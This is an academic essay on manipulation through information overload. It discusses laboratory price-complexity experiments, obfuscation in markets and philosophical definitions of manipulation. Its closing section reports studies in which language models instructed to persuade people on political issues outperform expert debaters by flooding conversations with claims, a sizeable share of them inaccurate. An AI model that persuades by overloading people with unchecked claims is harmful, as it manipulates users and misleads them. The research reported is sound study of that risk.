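In *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets*, a report for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Beckett (2024) had buyers choose between two sellers, whereas Jin and colleagues' receivers had a single report to interpret. The sellers offered identical objects, each of which cost 100 tokens to produce and was worth 800 to a buyer. In one version of the market, each seller posted a single price. In the others, sellers split the price into eight or sixteen parts, and buyers saw the parts but not the total. The 216 participants took turns as buyers and sellers.

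Buying the more expensive of two identical objects is a mistake. Buyers made it 1.2 per cent of the time with single prices, 12.3 per cent with prices split into eight parts and 17.8 per cent with prices split into sixteen. These rates are far below one half, as one would expect when buyers are confused but nobody steers them.

The effect on prices was much larger than the error rate suggests. Buyers paid 159 tokens on average when each price was a single number and 272 when it was split into sixteen parts. Even buyers who added everything up correctly paid more, because both sellers charged more. A seller who charges too much loses nearly all his customers when prices are easy to compare, but he keeps a few when some buyers make mistakes, so he has less reason to cut his price. Beckett's estimates suggest that a seller facing a cheap rival often did best by charging a higher, more complicated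 price instead of undercutting the rival.

Competition helped only partly. In a second experiment, complexity raised the prices buyers paid by about 69 per cent with two sellers and 38 per cent with four. But buyers made mistakes 9.9 per cent of the time with two sellers and 20.1 per cent with four. With four sellers there are more wrong answers to choose from, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the extra sellers made buyers worse at adding.

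Students in a laboratory may be less careful with tokens than consumers are with money. But Beckett also cites a field experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in which consumers were more likely to choose dominated financial products when the disclosure listed the price in parts instead of as a total. Reviews of research on divided prices find more varied results, which depend a good deal on how sellers present the parts.

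### Confusion and hidden costs in real markets

In *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, Carlin (2009) assumes that complexity keeps some buyers from finding out which firm is cheapest. Under this assumption, firms keep some market power even when their products are identical, and prices may rise as more firms enter. The model also implies that the sellers with the highest prices choose the most complexity. *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets* tested this by letting sellers choose tariffs with one, two or three parts. When computers played the buyers as Carlin's model describes them, expensive sellers did choose complex tariffs more often, but the evidence was weaker with human buyers.

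Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why competitors may not warn buyers about charges they overlook. In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests who don't think ahead spend $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which are assumed to cost Hilton nothing, so competition brings the advertised price of the room down to $80. A rival called Transparent could warn these guests and offer a room for $100 with free extras. But a guest who understands the warning can stay at Hilton for $80 and avoid the extras, say by taking a taxi instead of parking a car. If that inconvenience is equivalent to a $10 cost, Hilton costs her $90 in all, so she has no reason to switch, and Transparent gains no customers from the advertisement it paid for.

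The buyers in this model never think about the extras, as with the overlooked $6 fee, so they are not struggling with too much information. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3 per cent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Such buyers deliberate too little about a cost that somebody has hidden, unlike the phone customer, who can see all the costs and deliberates about them a great deal. Writers on obfuscation, the economists' word for making prices hard to find or compare, often discuss both cases together because the effect on prices can be similar.

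Online shops have used both. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied small retailers that sold computer memory through Pricewatch, a website that ranked offers by price. In its early days it was not uncommon for a shop to list a memory module at $1 and charge $40 for shipping. Pricewatch responded by capping basic shipping at $11 and later ranked offers by price including shipping.

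The retailers found other methods. One shop's order page had several upgrades already selected, so a buyer who wanted only the advertised item had to read the options and untick the boxes. A long list of shipping choices followed. The design both overloaded buyers and steered them, since anyone who stopped reading got the upgrades. Other shops honoured their Pricewatch prices only for people who telephoned, which is closer to sludge.

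A 1 per cent rise in the price of the cheapest memory modules reduced their sales by about 20 per cent or more, so a simple textbook rule would predict a markup of 3 to 6 per cent over cost. The firm that gave Ellison and Ellison its records earned about 12 per cent on average across its memory modules. Not all of the difference is due to confusion. A shop that cuts its advertised price attracts bargain hunters who won't buy upgrades, so shops have less reason to cut prices even if every buyer correctly foresees the whole bill. The 12 per cent figure also comes from a single firm. The study gives good evidence that retailers work hard to make comparison difficult, but less precise evidence of how much they earn by confusing people.

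### When people do not choose at all

The choice overload hypothesis is that having many options, rather than many facts about a few, makes people less willing to choose or less satisfied afterwards. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants in total, and found an average effect of virtually zero. Results varied considerably between experiments, and in some a larger selection made choosing easier or people happier.

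Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, by contrast, found a significant overall effect of larger selections once they accounted for the conditions in each experiment. The conditions that mattered included how complex the options were, how difficult the task was and how unsure people were of their preferences. Beckett mentions a further explanation, from Dean and colleagues (2022), who argue that most tests of choice overload had too few participants to detect it and that it may be much more common than older results suggest.

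The two meta-analyses conflict less than their headline results suggest. If a larger selection hurts in some settings and helps in others, one would expect an average effect near zero. A shop can't count on customers giving up just because it adds ten more phones to the shelf. They are more likely to give up if the phones are hard to compare and they don't know what they want, and inducing doubt can bring about the second condition.

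Neither result is much evidence about whether people choose correctly, because the experiments mostly measured outcomes such as satisfaction, regret and postponing a choice. The phone customer may be satisfied with plan B for years, even if choosing it was a mistake. The near-zero average is therefore no reason to doubt that Beckett's buyers made mistakes.

### A moment of confusion, then a simple offer

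Jin and colleagues' receivers and Beckett's buyers had nobody to advise them, so those experiments can't show what happens when a simple suggestion follows confusion. The closest evidence comes from a sales trick called disrupt-then-reframe. In *A Disrupt-Then-Reframe Technique of Social Influence*, Davis and Knowles (1999) had sellers go door to door with packs of cards for a charity. Some gave the price as three dollars. Others said it was 300 pennies, added that this meant three dollars, and then said, "It's a bargain." Roughly twice as many households bought the cards after hearing the second pitch. Neither the price in pennies nor the word "bargain" raised sales much alone, and the pennies had to come first.

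This fits the idea that confused people reach for the first thing that clears up their confusion. Kardes, Fennis, Hirt and colleagues (2007) add further support in *The Role of the Need for Cognitive Closure in the Effectiveness of the Disrupt-Then-Reframe Influence Technique*, where they found that the technique worked better on people who especially dislike leaving questions open.

The householder asked for 300 pennies is in a very different position from the buyer given forty pages. She is puzzled for a second or so, over a small sum that goes to charity, and nothing stops her from working out the price. Distraction may explain her response as well as relief does, since converting pennies leaves her less attention for thinking of objections. To test the phone seller's method properly, researchers would have to vary the length of the material and the presence of a recommendation independently,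 and see whether the recommendation sways more people when the material is long. The illustration with two plans can't settle this, because its premise is that half of the buyers follow the recommendation however confusing the material is.

### Whether deliberation uses up willpower

People often describe the customer as worn down. Psychologists once had a theory of this, called ego depletion, which held that self-control draws on a limited supply. In *Ego Depletion: Is the Active Self a Limited Resource?*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998) left hungry students alone with freshly baked chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes. Students told to eat only radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those allowed the chocolate lasted about 19. Baumeister and colleagues proposed that resisting the chocolate had used up part of that supply.

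Michael Cholbi (2014) applied the theory of ego depletion to manipulation in *The Implications of Ego Depletion for the Ethics and Politics of Manipulation*. If each act of self-control leaves less for the next, people are easier to manipulate late in a series of choices than at the start. A seller could then exploit this by presenting the most expensive option at the end of a long appointment. Cholbi inferred that more choices do not always make a society freer, and that people bear some responsibility for protecting themselves from manipulation because they can take steps against depletion.

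The theory has since done badly in large tests. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, ran the same experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. The depleted group did worse by 0.04 standard deviations, which is not significantly different from zero. Defenders of the theory objected that the tasks were poorly chosen. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, then tested 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, using procedures that experts had helped to develop. They found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, again not significant in the planned analysis. There may be a small effect, but not one as large as the difference between 8 minutes and 19.

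Cholbi's practical conclusions may still be right for other reasons, but they can't rest on the original theory that willpower is a supply that runs down with use. The account of overload given here doesn't need that theory, because it depends on a limit on how much someone can keep in mind at once. Beckett's buyers made more mistakes with sixteen parts than with one because the sum was harder, whatever they had done earlier in the day. A seller who keeps a customer in his shop for three hours may well get her to give in, since she is bored and has a bus to catch, but there is little evidence that resisting him for the first hour leaves her with less self-control for the third.

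## Whether overloading deliberation is manipulation

The phone seller's forty pages work because his customer can keep only so much in mind at once. That explains how he sells her plan B, but not whether he manipulates her. If he does, he is a problem for anyone who defines manipulation as influence that engages too little deliberation:

1. The seller manipulates his customer.
2. He engages her capacity for deliberation, and gets more deliberation out of her than one clear page would.
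3. So a manipulator need not fail to engage his target's capacity for deliberation.

This argument, the overload objection, is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the definition has to reject a premise or read "engage" in a special way. If the objection works, it shows only that there is another way to manipulate people, not that subliminal messages are harmless or aren't manipulation.

Gorin's cases of the man who earns trust with good advice and the candidate who hides her real priority already suggest that a manipulator can fully engage someone's reasoning. In both cases, the manipulator hides their aims and the target reasons well. The phone seller's case is different because he can admit that he earns a commission, and his customer's reasoning breaks down.

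The seller could do three things with the page that shows plan A is cheaper for a light user: remove it, print it in tiny type, or print it in ordinary type and add thirty-nine pages that she doesn't need. Sunstein counts burying key terms in fine print as manipulation. If the extra pages keep her from using the important one just as reliably, and the seller adds them for that reason, it is hard to see why the size of the type should matter and the number of pages shouldn't. So the fact that she had all the information and nobody hurried her doesn't seem enough to show that he didn't manipulate her.

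His reason for adding them matters. A colleague might hand out the same forty pages because head office prints nothing shorter, while wishing for a shorter version. But suppose the customer later finds a note in the seller's handwriting that reads "Light users get the long brochure. They give up at roaming." She could fairly ask, "Why wasn't I allowed to decide for myself?", which is the question Sunstein thinks victims of manipulation ask.

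### Better deliberation, not more of it

A defender of the definition can say that "sufficiently" refers to how well people deliberate. An hour spent lost in roaming tables then doesn't count as sufficient deliberation, however hard the customer tries. In a footnote, Sunstein ties the word to the degree of reflection. Read literally, that would make forty pages less manipulative than one, which can't be right. But he also writes of the right "kind" of deliberation, and his discussion of cigarette warnings supports the defender's reading too. He says that whether a graphic warning is manipulative depends partly on what people understand after they see it. If it improves the understanding of a large part of the population, there is a good argument that it doesn't manipulate.

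A researcher could run this test in the phone shop by giving some customers one clear page and others the forty pages, then asking each which plan would cost her less. If the customers with forty pages did worse, the pages would have increased deliberation but reduced understanding. On this reading, the seller has not sufficiently engaged anyone, and the second premise of the objection is false.

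This reply is reasonable, but it makes the definition depend on a standard of understanding that Sunstein doesn't provide. A patient choosing between two cancer treatments may be confused even after the best possible explanation. The natural standard is what the influencer could easily have done instead. The phone seller, for example, could easily have handed over one page. But a merely clumsy explainer also falls short of that standard, so the definition would have to say that the influencer fell short on purpose.

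Someone can also be misled while her understanding improves. The gambler who saw a long, genuine record from one slot machine learned something true about it and then chose the worse machine. Sunstein comes close to this problem in another footnote, where he allows that a compulsory label can be open to a charge of manipulation if it focuses attention on one of a product's many aspects. His example is labels on genetically modified food, which critics say raise concern where there is no objective reason for it. So the quality of deliberation has to include some balance in what a person learns. The definition is then about whether influence makes someone's reasoning serve her badly, and "engage" no longer describes that well.

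### The recommendation as a bypass

Another way to defend the definition is to divide the sale into two stages. First the pages make the customer give up on comparing the plans, and then she accepts the recommendation without deliberating about them. The seller therefore does fail to engage her deliberation when she chooses a plan.

This is true of some customers, but giving up can itself be a reasoned decision. A customer may judge that the saving isn't worth more of her time and that a phone shop probably knows its own products. She is then using her deliberative capacities in both stages. She no longer compares the plans on their merits, but someone who sensibly takes a mechanic's advice about her brakes doesn't weigh the options herself either.

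The reply also has trouble accounting for customers who never give up. In the illustration with two plans, about a quarter of the buyers who compared moderately confusing offers unaided miscalculated and chose the worse plan. A seller who earns a commission only on that plan would benefit from their mistake. Nothing bypassed these buyers' deliberation, because they deliberated to the end and acted on the result. But the seller did exactly the same thing to them as to the customers who followed his recommendation, and it would be odd if he had manipulated only one group.

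Sunstein's definition covers failed efforts as well as successful ones, so a defender could say that the seller was trying to get everyone to give up deliberating. But the seller may not care how they arrive at plan B. Some influencers also want people to go on deliberating. The pension adviser who keeps raising doubts makes no recommendation, and his client is still weighing the reasons when the year ends, so there is no second stage in which deliberation could be bypassed.

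### Exceeding a capacity and damaging it

It seems more natural to say that overload subverts deliberation. Gorin says that in active interference, a manipulator produces states of mind, such as compulsion or fear, that "overwhelm the manipulee's ability" to assess her beliefs and options or to act on her judgement. Confusion could plausibly be another such state.

The two cases differ, however, because fear makes citizens worse at judging a security bill, while the phone customer is still as good at comparing tariffs as she was when she walked in. The seller has given her a comparison that is too hard for her. If subversion means damaging a capacity, giving her the forty pages may not count as subversion.

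Gorin's purpose-based reading avoids this difficulty because it takes subverting someone's capacities to mean keeping those capacities from serving her ends. The customer wants the cheapest plan that covers her needs, and the pages keep her from finding it. On this reading, they subvert her capacities whether they damage them or exceed them.

Sunstein could readily accept this. In the 2015 draft he writes that many actions are manipulative because they appeal to fast thinking and because slow thinking is "subverted, tricked, undermined, or insufficiently involved". His definition keeps only the last of these, but he could restore the others by defining manipulation as influence that subverts deliberation or doesn't sufficiently engage it. This revision fits the phone seller better than either of the other replies. But it concedes the overload objection, because it counts the seller as manipulative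 on grounds that the original definition left out. It also raises the problems of defining manipulation as subversion, including the question of which ends and reasons count.

Some overload would be manipulation on this definition but not wrong. A chess player who is short of good moves may complicate the position so that her opponent, with two minutes on his clock, can't work it out. She influences his choice by giving him more than he can process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that trickery in games and sports may be manipulation that isn't wrong at all, since the usual presumption against it doesn't hold there. That seems right about the chess player, since she is playing against an opponent rather than dealing with a customer.

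### Obstruction and pressure

The last reply is that the seller obstructs his customer, perhaps wrongly, but doesn't manipulate them. Someone who locks a door or loses a form on purpose also obstructs people without manipulating them.

Sunstein's 2015 draft gives this reply some support. Writing about credit cards and mortgages, he calls complexity, which can defeat understanding, "one problem" and manipulation, such as the use of teaser rates, "another problem". But in the next paragraph he describes a short, simple credit card agreement as a direct response to the risk of manipulation, which is hard to explain unless the long version poses that risk. His later work is less ambivalent. He calls sludge "manipulation by a thousand cuts", and the closing chapter of his 2025 book, *Epilogue* (Sunstein 2025), describes manipulators who put friction in people's way and hide important features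 of a situation. On this later view, overload could still be manipulation even if it is classed as obstruction.

The comparison with a locked door isn't very good in any case. A gym that accepts cancellations only by post makes it harder for members to act on their opinion of the gym but doesn't change that opinion, while the forty pages change what the customer thinks she should buy. The encyclopedia entry makes a similar point about Iago, who tampers with Othello's mind by leaving a handkerchief where it will arouse his suspicion. Iago works through an object in Othello's surroundings, but he does more than rearrange those surroundings. The seller likewise chooses the brochure for its effect on what his customer believes.

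The seller is not mainly applying pressure either. Manipulative pressure attaches a penalty to refusing, as when a friend sulks. This customer can refuse plan B without penalty by going home, but finding out whether she should refuse now takes a lot of time and effort. If the seller also sighed at each question she asked, he would be adding pressure to the overload, and the two would be easy to tell apart.

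We could keep the definition unchanged by denying that he manipulates her. But then using fine print would count as manipulation while adding thirty-nine superfluous pages would not, which is a lot to accept just to keep one word of the definition.

### Suppressing evidence by burying it

Recent work on the ethics of argument supports the comparison with fine print. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna holds a strong pro-choice view. She knows some facts about foetal development that would probably make Bob wary of that view, but she thinks they shouldn't, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she does tell him is accurate and relevant, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

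Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for it:

- The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim.
- She believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
- She knows of something true that he might treat as important evidence against it.
- She deliberately doesn't mention it, because she fears it will mislead him.
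- He has no compelling reason to expect her to hold it back.

The fourth condition also covers evidence that the persuader mentions but tries to suppress, by putting it in the fine print or dropping it as an offhand remark in some other context. This is rational manipulation too. Giving prominence to other evidence isn't rational manipulation, since time is limited and a persuader may leave things out to cover what she regards as the most important points. Breakey adds that this excuse is weaker in a long document or conversation, where there was plenty of room.

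A seller who produces forty pages can't say that he had no space to make the important one easy to find. Breakey doesn't discuss overload, but burying a fact among useless pages to suppress it seems to be the same kind of act as putting it in fine print for that purpose. However, only the purpose separates suppression from ordinary emphasis. Two sellers could hand over identical brochures, one having put his best arguments first and the other having added thirty pages to hide his worst, and a customer who saw only the brochure couldn't tell which seller meant to hide something.

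The phone seller is not a rational manipulator in Breakey's sense, because he knows that plan A suits his customer better and so doesn't believe what he is trying to convince her of. Breakey stresses that an argument can fail one of the five conditions and still be wrong to make, so this doesn't excuse the seller. The second condition is meant to exclude people who mislead others more straightforwardly.

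It is harder to say whether sellers in general meet the fifth condition. People expect a salesperson to present one side, and a buyer who knows that evidence is missing can look for it elsewhere or walk away. But Breakey observes that persuaders usually present themselves as giving a complete case, because they are more convincing if they seem frank. Handing over forty pages of tariffs makes a shop seem frank. A customer would suspect a one-page flyer of leaving something out, but she has good reason to think the full tariffs are complete, and they are. Her ordinary caution about salespeople is directed at omissions, so it doesn't protect her from being overloaded.

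### Six cases

The seller's pages are only one kind of case. Five others change one or more of its features.

- **The surgeon's form.** A surgeon gives a patient thirty honest pages on an operation's risks because she wants him to know everything. He can't take it in, and he signs because she recommends the operation. She didn't intend to overwhelm him, so this isn't overload in the strict sense, which has to be deliberate.
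- **Announced overload.** The phone seller hands over the forty pages and says, "Most people give up on these and take what we recommend, which is why we use them."
- **Serial true doubts.** The pension adviser thinks his client should leave the expensive fund. He raises one true doubt after another so that the client will never get round to it.
- **Steering to the better plan.** A customer uses 30 gigabytes a month but insists on plan A because it has the lower price. Plan A charges her a dollar for each gigabyte above ten, so it would cost her $40 a month, and plan B would cost $30. The seller overloads her and recommends B because it is better for her.
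- **A matter of taste.** A woman falls in love with a red painting. Her husband prefers a blue one. He asks her about composition, resale value, winter light and whether she will tire of it, until she no longer knows what she likes and lets him choose.

Each verdict in the table is an inference from the wording of a definition, not its author's stated verdict. Verdicts marked "probably" or "unclear" depend on disputable details.

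| Manipulation as | Seller's pages | Surgeon's form | Announced overload | Serial true doubts | Steering to the better plan | Matter of taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little deliberation, judged by amount (Sunstein, 2015, read literally) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Disrespect for the capacity to deliberate (Sunstein, 2025) | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Covert influence (Susser and colleagues) | Probably | No | No | Probably | Probably | Probably |
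| Keeping capacities from serving the target's ends (a view Gorin rejects) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Deliberate failure to track reasons (Gorin, 2018) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Interference with responding to reasons (Renzo) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
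| Resemblance to the clearest cases (Cohen) | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |

All but one of the definitions count the seller as a manipulator, and the exception is the definition the overload objection is aimed at. This agreement is some evidence for the objection's first premise, but less than the number of definitions suggests. The definitions aren't independent, because philosophers built them to fit many of the same examples.

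The covert-influence verdict on the seller needs some defence, since his customer can see that the brochure is long. Susser and colleagues require that the target couldn't easily become aware of the influence, but she has little chance of discovering that the seller chose a long brochure so that she would give up. She will probably assume that it is long because it contains a lot she needs to know. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires a manipulator to use methods that obscure his intentions and make them deniable. Overload fits that description well, because the seller can say, if challenged, that he was only being thorough.

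### Intention and openness

The surgeon was being thorough. She doesn't count as a manipulator under most definitions because she wasn't trying to make her patient reason badly, and that seems right. Klenk's definition is the exception. Under it, she isn't a manipulator if she chose the form to reveal reasons to the patient, but she may be one if she uses it because the hospital's lawyers wrote it and it gets signatures. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues similarly that a manipulator may combine the aim of getting his way with recklessness about how he does it. A surgeon who has noticed that patients sign without understanding, and finds this convenient, is no longer just being honest and thorough.

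Doctors also have a mixed role. As Breakey points out, patients expect a doctor to argue for the treatment she thinks best, but also to raise anything they would find relevant to giving informed consent. Suppose a surgeon fears that her patient will overreact to a small risk of paralysis, so she mentions it only on page nineteen of the consent form, where she hopes he will miss it. She believes the operation is right for him, and he has no compelling reason to expect her to hide things. By Breakey's conditions she is rationally manipulating him, even though an honest surgeon might use an identical form.

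Announcing the purpose of an overload has less effect than one might expect. Sunstein says that subliminal advertising wouldn't become acceptable just because a cinema warned people about it. The comparison is imperfect, because a cinema-goer who stays in her seat can't use the warning, whereas the phone customer now knows to distrust the recommendation and can ask for a single page or come back with a friend. But the warning doesn't help her find the right rows. In the laboratory, most people who received complicated reports said afterwards that complexity was bad news, but they had still guessed too favourably while playing.

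On Breakey's account, someone who knows that a persuader is withholding evidence can decide whether to deal with him on those terms. The announcement therefore removes most of the customer's reason to complain if she can easily go to another shop, but not if she needs a contract that afternoon and has nowhere else to get one. She also hasn't consented just because she was warned. Sunstein thinks that consent can justify manipulation, as when an alcoholic asks his wife to use whatever techniques she can think of to help him stop drinking, but the phone customer has made no such request.

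### True doubts, good outcomes and matters of taste

The pension adviser is the case most likely to look innocent. The encyclopedia entry describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments after the listener has made clear that they are unwelcome, and says this wouldn't seem to be manipulation. The adviser also offers only true and relevant considerations. But the persistent arguer wants the listener to reach a conclusion, while the adviser wants to prevent one and would look for another doubt if the client answered them all.

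Each delay can be sensible on its own. Suppose that moving the pension would save the client $600 a year in charges. A week's delay then costs him about $12, which is a modest price for checking whether this is a bad moment to sell. The same is true of each doubt that follows, but after a year of such delays he has lost $600. He never deliberated carelessly or too little, so examining each step on its own won't reveal what went wrong. The adviser could have told him at the start how little each doubt mattered compared with the charges, as an honest adviser with the same doubts would have done.

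When overload leads someone to the better option, the definitions differ on whether it is manipulation. Under Gorin's 2018 definition, the seller who recommends plan B to the heavy user probably isn't manipulating her, since he would have recommended A if she had used less data. Under Renzo's, he probably is, because she makes the right choice for a poor reason. The seller closely fits Breakey's conditions, since he believes his claim and buries plan A's lower monthly price because he thinks that price will mislead her.

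Sunstein says that manipulation can leave people better off, and criticises Barnhill for excluding such cases. The criticism overlooks the word "typically" in her definition. Confusion about one's own bill is typically against a person's interest, so the definition can cover this case even though the customer benefits. More usefully, Sunstein says that a well-meaning manipulator should have to explain why he didn't try persuasion. This seller would find that difficult, because plan B really is $10 a month cheaper for his customer and he could show her so in two lines. He also steered her to plan B without her learning why it suits her, so the next person who mentions the price of plan A may well talk her out of it. Breakey makes the same point about beliefs that rest on suppressed evidence.

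The painting case is harder for Sunstein than any of the shop cases. His concession about properly automatic judgements concerns non-rational ways of changing them, as with the man who puts his flatmate off oysters. He assumes that rational arguments could change such judgements without manipulation. The husband asks only reasonable questions, yet his wife still seems to have a complaint. The choice called for little or no deliberation, but he made her deliberate a great deal, and the excess caused the harm. A definition that sets only a minimum amount of deliberation cannot count causing too much deliberation as manipulation.

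People will judge the painting case differently. If the painting costs a year's salary, resale value is a fair question, and a cautious husband might ask about it without wanting the blue one. The case is persuasive only if he asks because he expects the questions to spoil his wife's pleasure in the red one. But if he does, none of the replies based on information helps much, because she could find every fact about the painting that she needed.

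### What is wrong with overloading someone

The easiest objection to overload is that it harms people. The light user who takes plan B pays $10 a month more than she needs to, or $120 a year, and Sunstein says that a self-interested manipulator can resemble a thief who takes things without real consent. She also loses the hour she spent reading. The pages may also harm people they never confused, like the buyers in Beckett's experimental markets who added everything up correctly and still paid more. If we explain the wrong only by the confused customer's state of mind, we leave those buyers out.

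Harm can't be the whole explanation, though, because the heavy user gains $10 a month and may still resent how the seller treated her. Breakey argues that rational manipulation is wrong for three reasons connected with autonomy, all of which apply fairly well to deliberate overload. First, it goes beyond what the other person has agreed to. Breakey notes that it couldn't work if she understood and consented to it. Second, it fails to respect her as someone who can weigh evidence. Third, it takes over a decision that is hers to make, even if the persuader would make it better.

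The philosopher Sarah Buss has questioned whether manipulation undermines autonomy, since a manipulator usually leaves his target to make her own choice. Overload seems to strengthen Buss's argument, because the phone customer makes her own choice with more information than most buyers ever get. The encyclopedia entry suggests an answer in its point that false beliefs reduce people's ability to achieve their chosen ends, even when their values and reasoning are intact. The customer needn't believe anything false, but a fact she can't find is no more use to her than one the seller has withheld, so she is no better able to get the plan she wants.

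Buss's argument does show that the loss of autonomy is limited. The customer can cancel, ask a friend or try another shop next year, so calling her a puppet would be an exaggeration. A patient who signs a form before an irreversible operation has lost much more autonomy.

Disrespect better explains why the customer might be angry even if she lost nothing. Renzo holds that manipulators turn people's own agency against them, and overload is a good example because it works best on conscientious people. A customer who just asks which plan is cheapest for 6 gigabytes may get a straight answer, while one who thinks she ought to read everything ends up reading the roaming tables. The seller relies on her care to prevent the informed choice she is trying to make. He can do this without thinking she is stupid, because he only has to expect her to stop before page forty, as nearly everyone would.

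How disrespectful this is depends on the relationship between the two people. Sunstein thinks moral limits on influence are weaker, or at least different, in dealings that both sides understand to be instrumental, such as a job interview or an advertising campaign. Patricia Greenspan suggests more generally that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship. A rival company's lawyer who sends ten thousand documents the night before a hearing is behaving badly, but the other side has lawyers too and expects little kindness. A pension adviser who overwhelms his own client in a similar way is betraying that client.

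None of these objections uses the word "manipulation", so does it matter that overload is manipulation? Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation. On her view, when it is wrong, it infringes some other right, and there is no further wrong to explain. This fits the cases of the adviser and the surgeon, whose clients and patients have a right to usable advice whether or not failing to provide it is called manipulation.

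It suits the phone shop less well. As the encyclopedia entry says, Gibert has to find a right behind every wrongful case, and we must have independent grounds to believe in that right. A right not to receive too much accurate information would be strange, and a shop assistant doesn't clearly owe a stranger his best advice. It is plausible that the customer has a right that the seller not deliberately prevent her from understanding his offer, but this is so close to a right against being manipulated by overload that it hardly counts as independent. Someone who thinks the seller wrongs her may therefore have to say that impairing another person's reasoning for one's own ends is wrong in itself. They could say so without settling whether every such case is manipulation.

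The case of the surgeon's patient shows that something can also go badly wrong without manipulation. He has agreed to an operation whose risks he doesn't understand. His consent has the same defect it would have if the surgeon had written the thirty pages to confuse him, and in both cases she should briefly explain the main risks again before she operates.

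## Fact-heavy persuasion by conversational AI

A chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once and answer each objection within a second with several paragraphs of new facts, so it can overload far more people than a salesperson with printed brochures can. Studies of such conversations, mostly about politics, have found that the ones with the most factual claims tend to persuade best. It is less clear whether people are learning from the facts or receiving more of them than they can check.

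### Counting claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political opinion from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it by text with one of 19 large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, before rating it again. The models were told to win the participant over to a particular side, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

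They also randomly varied how the models argued. Models told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, both did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

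The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to rate their accuracy. Two professional fact-checkers assessed a sample of 198 messages, and their results agreed fairly closely with the model's. Across the different instructions, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, with a very wide margin of error (0.05 to 0.99). In a separate analysis, the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions.

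Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the share tended to fall as the models became more persuasive. When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. Without that instruction, it made fewer than 10, of which 78 per cent were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points and contained 22 claims on average, about 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

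The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. Telling one model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### AI against expert persuaders

If the number of claims matters this much, AI should have an advantage over people, who can't type as fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the ten policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, and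 AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To narrow this gap, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They also restricted some of the AI persuaders to messages of human length at human speed.

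| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | n/a |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | 4.1 points lower |

The restricted AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, so AI's advantage depended on how much it could write and how quickly. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

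But the table also suggests that the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of about 4 points, but there was no gain from 5 to 12. The debaters were apparently as persuasive with five claims as the restricted AI was with twelve, perhaps because they chose better ones or did something else well. The figure of about 5 for the debaters follows from Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54 per cent.

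Six researchers worked on both the 2025 and the 2026 studies, which recruited from the same online platform, so the later result is not an independent replication. Schoenegger and colleagues had attributed an AI's advantage over paid human persuaders partly to emphatic words that convey conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this rival explanation. In the 2026 conversations, AI used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its lead.

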